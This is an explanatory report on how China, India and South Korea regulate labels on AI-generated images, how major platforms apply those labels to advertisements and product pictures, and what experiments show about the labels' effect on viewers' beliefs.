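The labelling measures contain no fines of their own. They refer regulators to other laws, so the penalty depends on what else the seller or platform has done.

China has a more specific rule for live selling. Its market and cyberspace regulators issued measures on live e-commerce (*直播电商监督管理办法*, 2025) that, since 1 February 2026, have required anyone who sells with an AI-generated presenter to keep reminding viewers that the presenter is AI-generated. The business that runs the broadcast is responsible for the presenter's conduct. If it fails to label the presenter and refuses to correct this, or if the case is serious, the market regulator can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless another law sets a different penalty.

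China's Cyberspace Administration has acted against platforms for missing labels, concluding several investigations on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. MLex's *China tightens platform rules, flags AI-generated ad risks ahead of online sale* (2026) reports that the market regulator named AI-generated advertising as a new focus in June.

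The best-documented fines against advertisers are for false content. On 13 November 2026, a district regulator in Guangzhou imposed a 68,288 yuan fine on the company behind Fang Taozi, the AI-generated heroine of a short drama series. In an advertisement for coloured contact lenses, she said she wore them all day and found them comfortable. 千龙网 reports that the company made up the effect of using the product and broke the special rules on advertising medical devices. 顾 (2026) writes in *虚拟人“代言”美瞳，AI营销岂能以假乱真* that this may be the first Chinese penalty over an AI-generated endorser.

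In a smaller case, a regulator in Sichuan fined a man 3,000 yuan for sharing three sales videos that used AI to imitate an Olympic champion. The videos advertised eggs and bamboo chopsticks (薛 and 陈, 2026, *主播编造“助农推荐官”身份营销，被市监罚款逾1万*). Neither fine was for leaving an AI label off an accurate picture.

Sellers whose pictures differ from the goods face a bigger risk under consumer law. Experts in 央视新闻's *卖家秀模特长三条腿？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, say that using an AI-generated model is legal, but that sellers are at risk if the garment is substantially different from the picture or they pass the picture off as a real photograph. Fang adds that hiding an AI label can help prove intent to defraud. A defrauded buyer can claim punitive damages, normally three times the price.

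### India's rules for platforms and software

India amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The rules set out what online intermediaries must do to keep their protection from liability for users' content. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends information on another person's behalf. The definition covers social networks and online marketplaces, but not a brand that shows its own pictures on its own website.

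The amendment introduces the term "synthetically generated information" for audio, visual or audiovisual content that is created or altered with a computer, appears real, and depicts a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. The definition excludes ordinary editing, such as colour correction, that does not materially change the content.

Companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must ensure that it carries a prominent label. Business Today (2026) reports that the rules also require permanent metadata. The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is. An advertiser on Instagram therefore has to answer this question, although the legal duty belongs to the platform.

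India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture's surface, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). On a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels, that would have been a band 150 pixels high across the full width, enough to hide the hem of a dress. The final rules dropped the percentage and require companies to "prominently label" the content, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). This is better for product pictures, but it lets platforms decide how small a prominent label can be.

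The rules set no fine for a missing label. Instead, a platform that neglects its duties can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which may deter a large company more than a modest fine would. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, but this deadline doesn't apply to a picture merely because AI made it.

The influencer guidelines of the Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's self-regulator, require virtual influencers to tell consumers prominently that they are not dealing with a real human being. An invented woman who recommends a dress on her Instagram account clearly needs this notice. It is doubtful whether an anonymous AI-generated catalogue model does, since she has no followers and does not recommend products.

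### South Korea's law and its unfinished plan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires AI businesses to label generative AI output, and to make clear to users that the output is AI-generated when it is hard to distinguish from reality. Fines can reach 30 million won, but the government has promised a transition period of at least a year before imposing them.

Digital Today points out that the duty applies only to AI businesses. These include a company that sells an image generator, but not a clothing shop that uses the generator to make its catalogue. If the shop removes the label before publishing the picture, the act does not clearly require anyone to replace it. The duty could apply to a shop that offers its own virtual try-on, because the shop provides an AI service to its customers.

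The government announced a separate plan for advertisements in December 2025. PBS reports that the plan was a response to false advertisements in which invented experts or deepfakes of celebrities promoted weight-loss pills, cosmetics and illegal gambling. Advertisers would have to label AI-generated advertisements, and platforms would have to ensure that they did. The government hoped to change the necessary laws by early 2026.

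South Korea's timetable slipped. A bill to preserve AI labels online reached the National Assembly only on 18 June 2026 and was under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels*. In November, Rijo listed the EU, India, China and New York, but not South Korea, as places where some advertisements must carry AI labels.

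The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the consumer and competition authority, has proposed a narrower duty. Its draft of 8 April 2026 would require businesses to disclose AI-generated virtual people in advertisements, according to MLex's *South Korea to require disclosure of AI characters in advertisements* (2026). The draft would amend the commission's guidelines on recommendations and endorsements, so it fits virtual people who recommend a product better than those who only model it.

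A different amendment has been in force since 7 July 2026. It prohibits distributing "false or manipulated information" online and requires large platforms to handle reports about it, according to BKL, a Korean law firm. According to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026), courts can award up to five times the proven loss against news organisations and influencers who spread such information for profit or to cause harm. An influencer who knowingly promotes a dress with a false picture might face such a claim, but the amendment doesn't require labels on accurate pictures.

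### The three systems compared

| | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Any AI-made content | A realistic AI-made person or event | Output of a generative AI service |
| Who has the duty | Generating services, platforms and the seller | Tools and platforms | AI businesses |
| Form of the label | Visible text and metadata | Prominent label and permanent metadata | Notice or label, clearer for realistic output |
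| Main sanction | Penalties under other laws; up to 100,000 yuan in live selling | Loss of protection from liability | Up to 30 million won after the transition period |

The differences matter for a shop that makes the four test pictures with somebody else's software and posts them on a large platform.

| Test picture | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented woman, accurate dress | The shop must declare it | Yes, through the tool or platform | No duty on the shop |
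| B: digital replica, accurate dress | The shop must declare it | Yes, through the tool or platform | No duty on the shop |
| C: real model, flattering generated garment | The shop must declare it | Unclear | No duty on the shop |
| D: flattering generated product | The shop must declare it | Probably not | No duty on the shop |

It is unclear how India's rules apply to picture C, because the model is real and only her jacket is generated. A platform could treat the whole picture as a false depiction of her, or treat the jacket as a change to a product. Picture D shows neither a person nor an event. In South Korea, the software company must label all four pictures when it generates them, but the shop can publish them without repeating the label.

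Each country's general advertising law still applies to misleading pictures of products. In India, for example, an advertising image that makes a jar of face cream look better than the real one can be unlawful even if it is not "synthetically generated information".

### Label everything, or only what may deceive?

In China, a seller's duty to disclose depends on whether AI generated the picture. The EU requires a visible label only if the picture would falsely appear authentic or truthful. India's test is closer to the EU's because it also depends on how real the content looks.

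A rule that requires labels on AI-generated images is easier to apply than one that requires them only on misleading images. Sellers know whether they used an image generator, and platforms can often tell from the metadata, but metadata can't show whether a pictured dress matches the real one. Sellers also don't have to judge whether their own pictures are misleading, a judgment in which they have an obvious conflict of interest. Chinese retailers don't have to argue, as European ones do, about whether an AI-generated model counts as an "existing" person.

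A broad rule also suits the problem Chinese officials emphasise. In *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, presents labelling as a response to the use of AI to invent and spread false information. A platform can't know in advance which pictures will mislead people, so it makes sense to label them all.

The drawback is that the honest picture A gets the same label as the flattering picture C. If shoppers take the label as a warning, honest sellers may lose customers by using it, and dishonest sellers have a reason to buy pictures without watermarks.

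Labelling only potentially deceptive pictures makes each label more informative to shoppers and burdens fewer sellers, but someone has to decide which pictures qualify. Since a label cannot make up for a false picture of a product, this approach works best for preventing mistaken beliefs about people, such as the belief that a film star posed for picture B.

Chinese shoppers seem to want real product photographs as well as labels. In a survey of 1,334 people that China Youth Daily published during the November 2026 sales, 62.7% wanted prominent labels on AI-generated pictures, and 57.6% would accept such pictures only alongside detailed photographs of the actual product, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026). A photograph would have been more useful than a label to Zhou Ting, a student who waited a month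 for a dress and received one with a completely different hem.

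## How do platforms, marketplaces and retailers label AI-made pictures?

Most large platforms have a label for AI-made pictures, but on advertisements viewers often have to open a menu to see it. Audits show that many AI-made pictures carry no label. Nearly all of these labels disclose only how a picture was made, so a shopper can't use them to check whether the dress in the picture matches the dress on sale.

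### From the image generator to the viewer

Rijo explains that a visible label is the last of four steps, and a different party handles each one. Suppose a boutique uses one of Adobe's generative tools to make picture A, which shows the invented woman in an accurately depicted dress, and then uses it in an online ad.

1. Adobe's software writes a machine-readable mark into the file.
2. The boutique uploads the picture and declares whether it contains AI-made material.
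3. The platform looks for marks in the file. It may also run a classifier, which is software that estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it.
4. The platform displays a label on the advertisement or in a menu.

If the boutique honestly declares that a picture is AI-made, the platform doesn't need to detect anything. If it declares nothing, the platform can label the picture only if the mark survives until the third step and the platform can read it.

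### What the marks record and how they get lost

Adobe's mark is a signed record in the file's metadata that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The record may include the application, the AI model, the date and time, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified an existing one. Adobe attaches it automatically, and users cannot switch it off for content that the new transparency laws cover. The signature lets software detect changes to the record, but it doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it.

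Metadata is often lost by accident, and not only through screenshots. TikTok (2025) warns that labels based on metadata may disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. A shop's own website can also remove the metadata. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, urges website publishers not to strip metadata from images, and its *Google reminds publishers and merchants not to strip metadata from images* extends the appeal to shop software such as Magento and WooCommerce. Picture A could therefore lose its mark before any shopper copies it.

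SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, can survive the loss of a picture's metadata, but redrawing the picture with another generator or cropping it to a small area can weaken or remove the watermark. A SynthID check shows whether the watermark is present, but not the editing history that a C2PA record can contain. Google adds both the watermark and a C2PA record to pictures from its advertising tools, whatever the advertiser declares, according to PPC Land's *Advertisers face mandatory AI ad labels across Google's five platforms* (2026).

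A mark that survives is useful only if the next platform can read it. TikTok announced its own invisible watermark in November 2025, but only TikTok can detect it, so it doesn't help a viewer who sees the same video on Instagram. Metadata can fail in a similar way. Meta AI, Meta's image generator, labels its pictures as AI-generated with a simpler IPTC tag. Instagram recognised some of these pictures in March 2026, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026).

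### Labels on the advertisement and behind a menu

Google announced a panel called "How this ad was made" on 9 July 2026. It indicates whether AI created or edited an advertisement, and viewers worldwide can open it from the three-dot menu on advertisements in Search, YouTube and Discover (Sharma, 2026, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*). The panel also covers advertisements that Google places on other websites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads requires disclosure for AI-generated content*.

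Google puts a label on the advertisement itself only where local rules require one. Google's *AI content labels* lists these places as the EU, India and New York State. Elsewhere, such as in Texas, a shopper would have to open a menu to learn that a picture was AI-made.

In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised a more visible label for advertisements in which its own tools had generated a photorealistic person, with "AI info" appearing beside the word "Sponsored" (Pavón, 2025, *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*). In June 2026, Meta began moving the labels to "About this ad", a screen behind the three-dot menu. According to its help page, a label will now only sometimes appear beside "Sponsored" as well. The same update extended the labels to pictures made with other companies' tools, so more advertisements should have one, but the label on a synthetic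 model made with Meta's tools may be harder to find than before.

Advertisers can get the more visible label by declaring their use of AI in places with a disclosure law. The declaration is a small checkbox that is easy to miss, according to Jon Loomer's trade blog post *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More*. Loomer thinks nobody will take the steps needed to find the label in the menu.

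Meta's own figures partly support this. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed "AI info" on ordinary posts more than 380 billion times, and users clicked on the label or took some other action about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 displays, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Many people presumably read the label and saw no need to click, so the figures don't measure how many noticed it. But when a label is behind a menu, viewers have to click to see it, and an advertisement gives them no obvious reason to look for it.

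TikTok puts the label on the advertisement. The advertiser can switch on a notice that appears at the bottom (TikTok, 2025) or add its own caption, watermark or sticker. The notice doesn't carry over to a duplicated campaign, so the advertiser has to switch it on again.

YouTube asks uploaders a yes-or-no question about AI use. Answering "Yes" adds a label, which may appear on the video player if the content is photorealistic, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. Labels for animated or other non-photorealistic content may appear only in the expanded description. PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see* (2026) reports that YouTube moved its labels to more prominent positions from May 2026.

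Pinterest labels AI-made pictures more visibly in ordinary posts than in advertisements. When a user opens an ordinary post, the words "AI modified" can appear in the picture's bottom left corner, according to Social Media Today. For advertisements, Pinterest discloses the use of AI only under "Why am I seeing this ad?", so shoppers have to search for it.

### What happens if the seller declares nothing

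TikTok has the strictest rule for commercial advertisements. It rejects or restricts an advertisement if it finds undisclosed AI-generated content, according to TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025). *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026), by the marketing agency Stellar Search, describes a stricter version from 21 July 2026, with penalties that rise from a warning to a permanent ban. According to the agency, a generated background now needs a label, whereas TikTok's 2025 policy treated a changed background as a minor edit. An advertiser who follows the agency's advice will, at worst, add a label that TikTok doesn't require.

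Declaring AI use is optional in Google's software for large advertisers, and leaving the field blank produces no label. Google can still add a label itself if the law requires it, if another platform signals the use of AI, or if one of Google's fully automated tools made the advertisement. The advertiser cannot remove a label that Google has added. A declaration in one Google product doesn't carry over to another, so a shop that uploads the same picture separately to two of them has to declare it twice.

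Neither Google nor Meta has announced that it will reject every unlabelled commercial advertisement made with AI, according to TechWyse's *Google and Meta Turn AI Ad Disclosure Into Campaign Data*. Meta does, however, reject political advertisements that lack the required disclosure, and may penalise repeat offenders, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. A shop that hides its use of AI therefore risks less from Meta than a political campaign does, although it could still break the law.

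For picture A, the policies have these results where no local law requires a label:

| Platform | Can a shopper see the label without clicking? | If the seller declares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Google advertisements | No | No label unless Google adds one |
| Meta advertisements | Not usually | A label in the menu if Meta detects AI |
| TikTok advertisements | Yes | Rejection or restriction if TikTok detects AI |
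| YouTube videos | Usually, if photorealistic | YouTube may add a label |
| Pinterest advertisements | No | A disclosure in the menu if the metadata survives |

### When the label falls on a real photograph

Automatic labels can also mislead people into thinking that a real photograph was made by AI. In May 2024, Meta introduced the label "Made with AI" and applied it partly by reading marks in the image file. Photographers soon found it on real photographs that they had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Meta's software had correctly detected the use of AI, but the label suggested that the whole picture was artificial.

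Meta changed the label to "AI info" on 1 July 2024 after complaints, Rijo reports. The new wording is no longer false for a retouched photograph, but it is less informative. According to The Verge, clicking the label showed the same explanation as before, which covered both fully generated pictures and photographs edited with AI tools.

This matters for picture C, in which a photographed model wears a flattering generated jacket. The "AI info" label could appear on picture C because the jacket was generated, and on an accurate photograph because someone used AI to remove a lamp from the background. A shopper couldn't tell the two apart by the label. C2PA metadata can distinguish a generated picture from a modified one, so platforms could at least display that difference, as the EU's "AI generated" and "AI modified" icons do. Neither icon would identify the jacket as the part that changed.

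Classifiers can also make a different mistake and flag a picture that contains no AI-made content. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto-moderation* quotes a Pinterest user who repeatedly appealed against "AI modified" labels on their own artwork. Pinterest removed the labels each time, then put them on the user's next pictures. A few complaints can't establish how common such errors are, but a wrong label on a shop's photograph of its clothes could make the clothes seem less real than they are.

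### How often labels appear

The best evidence comes from two audits by the news site Indicator, whose staff made and posted AI-generated pictures and videos, then counted the labels. In the autumn of 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labeled only 169 of 516 posts, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Indicator also found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

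For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated pictures and videos. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts with a label |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Labelling also depended heavily on which generator was used. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, which suggests that the system can work when the AI company adds a mark that the platform can read. Meta was apparently not adding C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

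Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, raised the same problem in a decision on a deceptive post. It expressed concern about reports that Meta applied the standard inconsistently and labelled only part of the output from its own tools (Oversight Board, 2026).

AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, instead looked for AI-made imagery already in search results. TikTok had labelled about half of the AI-made imagery found on its platform, and Instagram 23%. The Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Indicator's result. On TikTok, many users had disclosed AI only in a long list of hashtags, where viewers could easily miss it.

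Platforms prefer to publish the total number of items they have labelled. TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made by July 2026, according to ChannelX (2026), up from 1.3 billion in November 2025. These totals don't show what share of AI-made videos is labelled, because nobody knows how many AI-made videos there are.

None of these audits tested paid advertisements from shops. Advertisers must go through a formal submission process and can lose money if a platform rejects an advertisement, so they may declare AI more often than ordinary users do, but they also have a commercial reason not to. An audit could settle this by placing test advertisements with AI-generated models and checking both the picture and the menu for a label.

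### Industry codes and retailers' own labels

Trade bodies mostly advise advertisers to label only the pictures that could mislead. The IAB, an American trade body for online advertising, published a framework in 2026 that recommends disclosure when AI materially affects authenticity, identity or representation in a way that could mislead consumers. Changing the colour of a wall would not normally meet this materiality test. Picture A is harder to judge, because the advertiser applies the test and can argue that a false belief about the model isn't material.

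The British Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) leaves room for argument about whether synthetic models need a label. Under the guide, advertisers should consider whether a picture could leave a reasonable consumer unsure what it is or where it came from. The guide also mentions AI-generated spokespersons and brand ambassadors whom people could mistake for real. Both points favour labelling a realistic synthetic model, especially one who speaks. But the guide's risk table puts general creative content without real people's likenesses in the lowest category, which needs only automated screening and occasional checks. A retailer could use that category to justify publishing images of hundreds of synthetic models with very little review.

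According to the guide, an advertisement that uses picture C is probably unlawful if the AI affects how people interpret a claim about the product and might change their decision to buy. The guide also says advertisers should never use deceptive content, even with a disclosure. The guide is voluntary, so it adds advice on good practice to existing law but no new penalties.

A retailer can also put its own label on the picture, as H&M says it does with its digital replicas. Unlike a platform's label, this can stay with the picture in the shop, on Instagram and in a screenshot. The retailer can also be more specific than "AI", for example by stating that the model is generated but the garment is a photograph.

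Google changed its rules in July 2026, and its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) confirms that AI labels do not break its ban on text over advertising images. Google may trim the edges of a picture, so it advises advertisers to keep labels out of the outer 5.5% on every side. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide, that is 55 pixels from the left and right edges. Google's automatic image enhancements can also crop out a label unless the advertiser turns them off.

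Some brands avoid having to label AI-made models by leaving people out of their pictures. Kirti Poonia, co-founder of the AI imagery company Caimera, told the trade press that some clients had switched to pictures of clothes lying flat or "ghost" shots, in which an invisible body seems to fill the garment. FashionUnited's *How new AI disclosure laws are reshaping fashion advertising* (2026) presents this as an effect of the new disclosure laws. New York's law doesn't apply to these pictures because they contain no synthetic performer. But if AI generates the garment, it may still look better in the picture than it really is, and shoppers don't see a notice that might have made them suspicious. Public criticism of AI imagery gives brands another reason to choose pictures without people. According to FashionUnited, Mango and H&M are among the brands that have faced it.

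### Product listings

Google has a separate rule for the product pictures that shops upload to Merchant Center, the service that supplies its shopping results. Since February 2024, every AI-generated picture uploaded there has needed an IPTC metadata tag. Google's *AI-generated content* lists one value of the tag for pictures generated by a trained AI model and another for composites with synthetic elements. Picture A, which is fully generated, would get the first value, and picture C, which shows a generated jacket on a photographed model, would probably get the second. According to PPC Land, the new declaration setting largely supersedes the tag, but Google still requires the tag on its help page.

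The tag could help Google sort pictures, but shoppers can't see it. None of its possible values indicates that the jacket looks better in the picture than in reality. Even if Google displayed the full tag beside picture C, a buyer would learn only that part of the picture was synthetic.

Rules against misleading advertisements are more relevant to C than any label. Google prohibits deceptive advertisements whether or not AI made them, and TikTok bans those that show one product and link to another. TikTok could use its rule against a shop that advertises a wool coat and sells a polyester one under a different picture. It is less likely to detect C, because the shop can use the same flattering picture in the advertisement and on its website, so a reviewer who compares the two would see no difference.

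Since October 2026, Etsy has required sellers to show real photographs of their goods, which deals with this problem more directly. A buyer could compare the generated jacket with a photograph of the actual one and notice that the waist is wider or the lining is missing. Etsy still has to make sure that the photograph is genuine, and one photograph can't show how the jacket fits every body. But the photograph gives the buyer evidence about the product, even if she never learns which software made the other pictures.

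## Do labels change what viewers believe about a picture?

An "AI-generated" label makes viewers slightly more sceptical of a picture and of any claim that comes with it, whether the claim is true or false. Viewers also become a little more trusting of pictures without a label, although some of those are AI-made too.

A label can help a shopper only if she notices it, understands it, changes her mind about where the picture came from, and then draws the right conclusion about the product. Researchers have tested the first three steps with faces, news and political posts. For clothes, there is hardly any evidence on the last step.

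### How well do people do without a label?

People need a label less the more easily they can recognise AI-generated pictures on their own. Estimates of how well they do this range from barely better than guessing to quite well, depending mainly on the pictures.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report one of the higher accuracy rates. They asked 1,664 adults to judge whether each of 20 portraits was real or AI-generated. Half were photographs, and half came from the July 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People on phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than people on computers, but participants chose their own device, so the small screen may not be the cause.

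Age made a much bigger difference. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Other tests have produced much lower scores. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time. The quiz used images from older generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't tell the difference*. It also included photographs in which software had replaced only part of the scene, which is how a shop could make picture C. In Pavão (2025), *We are not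 able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people were right 54% of the time on average.

Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, which probably explains much of the gap. Retailers make a similar selection when they reject odd-looking results, so the lower scores may be a better guide to how well shoppers can recognise AI-generated pictures. Generators have also improved since these tests. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes the pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 as more realistic than those in earlier collections. But full-length fashion pictures may be easier to recognise than portraits because they show hands, seams and buttons, which generators can get wrong and most portraits leave out.

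All these participants knew that some of the pictures were AI-generated and were trying to spot them, which a shopper looking for a coat has no particular reason to do.

AI models can now beat people at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified 92.8% correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated face but also classed 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made, so a platform that relied only on that model would falsely label many real portraits.

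### Do viewers notice the label?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) held online discussions with 18 social media users from the EU and the United States for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. AI labels had played no significant role for most of them so far, and some had never heard of them. Many had not noticed labels even on platforms that had already introduced them.

Participants notice labels more easily in experiments than in ordinary advertising, because researchers often mention the labels beforehand and put them on the picture. The results therefore show how a label affects people who have seen it, but they are little evidence of how a label works in a menu that nobody opens.

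Eye-tracking shows in more detail what happens after a viewer sees the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces for four seconds each. The faces appeared either with a box in the bottom right corner that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or with no box. The researchers put some of the labels on the wrong faces.

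Labels didn't change how quickly people first looked at a picture, but they made each pause of the eyes afterwards about 5% shorter. On AI-generated faces, viewers also made about 4% more pauses, perhaps because they were checking the face against the label. Viewers didn't clearly spend more time on the picture overall.

The researchers also recorded electrical brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). Wrong labels seemed to produce a stronger P3, a response that occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appears and that psychologists associate with reassessing what one sees. The response was an estimated 0.17 microvolts stronger than for unlabelled faces, with a plausible range from -0.02 to 0.36, so there may be no effect.

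The effect, if it is real, may not apply to convincing pictures. Mitrevska and colleagues first selected AI-generated faces that other people reliably recognised as AI-generated, so a "Made by a human" label on one of them contradicts what the viewer can see. If a synthetic model looks entirely real, nothing in the picture would alert a shopper to a wrong label.

### What do viewers take the label to mean?

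A label can tell viewers how a picture was made or warn them that it may mislead, two purposes that Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Labeling AI-generated content*. An origin disclosure such as "AI-generated" serves only the first purpose, but viewers may still take it as a warning.

A label's wording affects what viewers believe about a picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study by Epstein and others in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Gamage and others compared ten label designs and found that all ten made viewers believe AI had generated or edited the content, though viewers trusted some labels more than others.

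Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. They assumed the label meant that AI had done all the work, though they did not take it to mean "false".

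A shopper could easily make the same mistake about picture A, in which the woman is invented but the dress is accurate. A shopper who reads "AI-generated" and assumes that software invented everything will doubt the dress as well. One content creator interviewed for LeeYouk (2026), *Unspectacular Feed*, feared this reaction. The creator had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but hadn't disclosed it, worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

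A notice that states which parts of a picture AI made should reduce the confusion. LeeYouk tested a more elaborate version with 15 viewers, showing them which parts AI had changed and why. Viewers said the information made them more aware of partial edits, but they could approve of a disclosure and still distrust what the picture showed.

### Does the label change what viewers believe?

The largest experiments on labelled pictures are in Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In October and December 2023, a total of 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and the rest had labels that varied in wording.

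In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. This means about 56% of people who saw the label would believe the claim less than the average person who saw no label, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

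The second experiment combined statements about how the picture was made with a warning that it could mislead people. Participants also judged how credible the picture itself was. The first three rows below show the average effect of including each statement, and the last row compares a combined label with no label.

| What the label states | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the picture |
|---|---|---|
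| AI generated the picture | -0.18 | -0.23 |
| Someone edited or altered it | -0.12 | -0.24 |
| It could mislead people | -0.14 | -0.11 |
| AI generated it and it could mislead people | -0.34 | -0.38 |

The labels changed viewers' beliefs about both the picture and the claim. The statements about origin lowered the picture's credibility about twice as much as the warning did, but had about the same effect on belief in the claim. Telling people how a picture was made seems to work best at changing what they believe about the picture itself.

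A German experiment found an effect of similar size. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events had really happened. Labels reduced belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the most representative sample, 3,861 British adults chosen at random from postal addresses. Participants read a news article, with a picture, about universal basic income. Adding a notice that ChatGPT had produced the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The notice had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

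The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.160 points less among the half of participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, so part of the effect may come from unfamiliarity with AI. The survey was done in mid-2024, when only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT every week. The same label might have a weaker effect now that AI is much more familiar.

A label can also change where people think a message came from without making it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not reduce this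 effect.

Those messages were text, and an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a picture of a dress is useful only if it is accurate. Still, a shopper who knows AI made the picture may remember a neat waist and order the dress with that in mind.

### Do labels help people tell true from false?

A label that lowers belief in a picture helps viewers only if the content is false. Every picture in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so a viewer who distrusted anything with a label would have seemed well informed. An experiment testing whether labels improve people's judgment must also include true claims with AI-generated pictures and false claims with ordinary photographs.

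Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran such an experiment in April 2025 with 1,354 people from the EU and the United States. Each participant judged the claims in 24 news-style posts, six of each kind in the table. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated picture, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

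| Kind of post | Example | Correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated picture, false claim | A mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | More |
| AI-generated picture, true claim | Lady Gaga will appear in the series *Wednesday* | Fewer |
| Photograph, false claim | An unknown species has appeared at Chernobyl | Fewer |
| Photograph, true claim | Someone tried to save ballots from arson | No clear change |

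The benefit in the first row was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI-generated picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The losses in the next two rows slightly outweighed this gain. A score for telling true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. That difference is small and only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

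The pattern suggests that people took an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true, instead of examining the claim. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes the same confusion between a picture's authenticity and the truth of its content. The news site The Debrief reports an experiment with science posts in which an AI label made false posts more credible and correct ones less so. The results for false content differ, but the studies all found that labels can reduce belief in true content.

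Participants kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong, and they were poor at judging whether the labels were right. In the group with perfect labelling, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI-generated pictures, only slightly fewer than the 72% in the group that had actually seen some. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but viewers evidently can't be expected to notice and correct a platform's mistakes.

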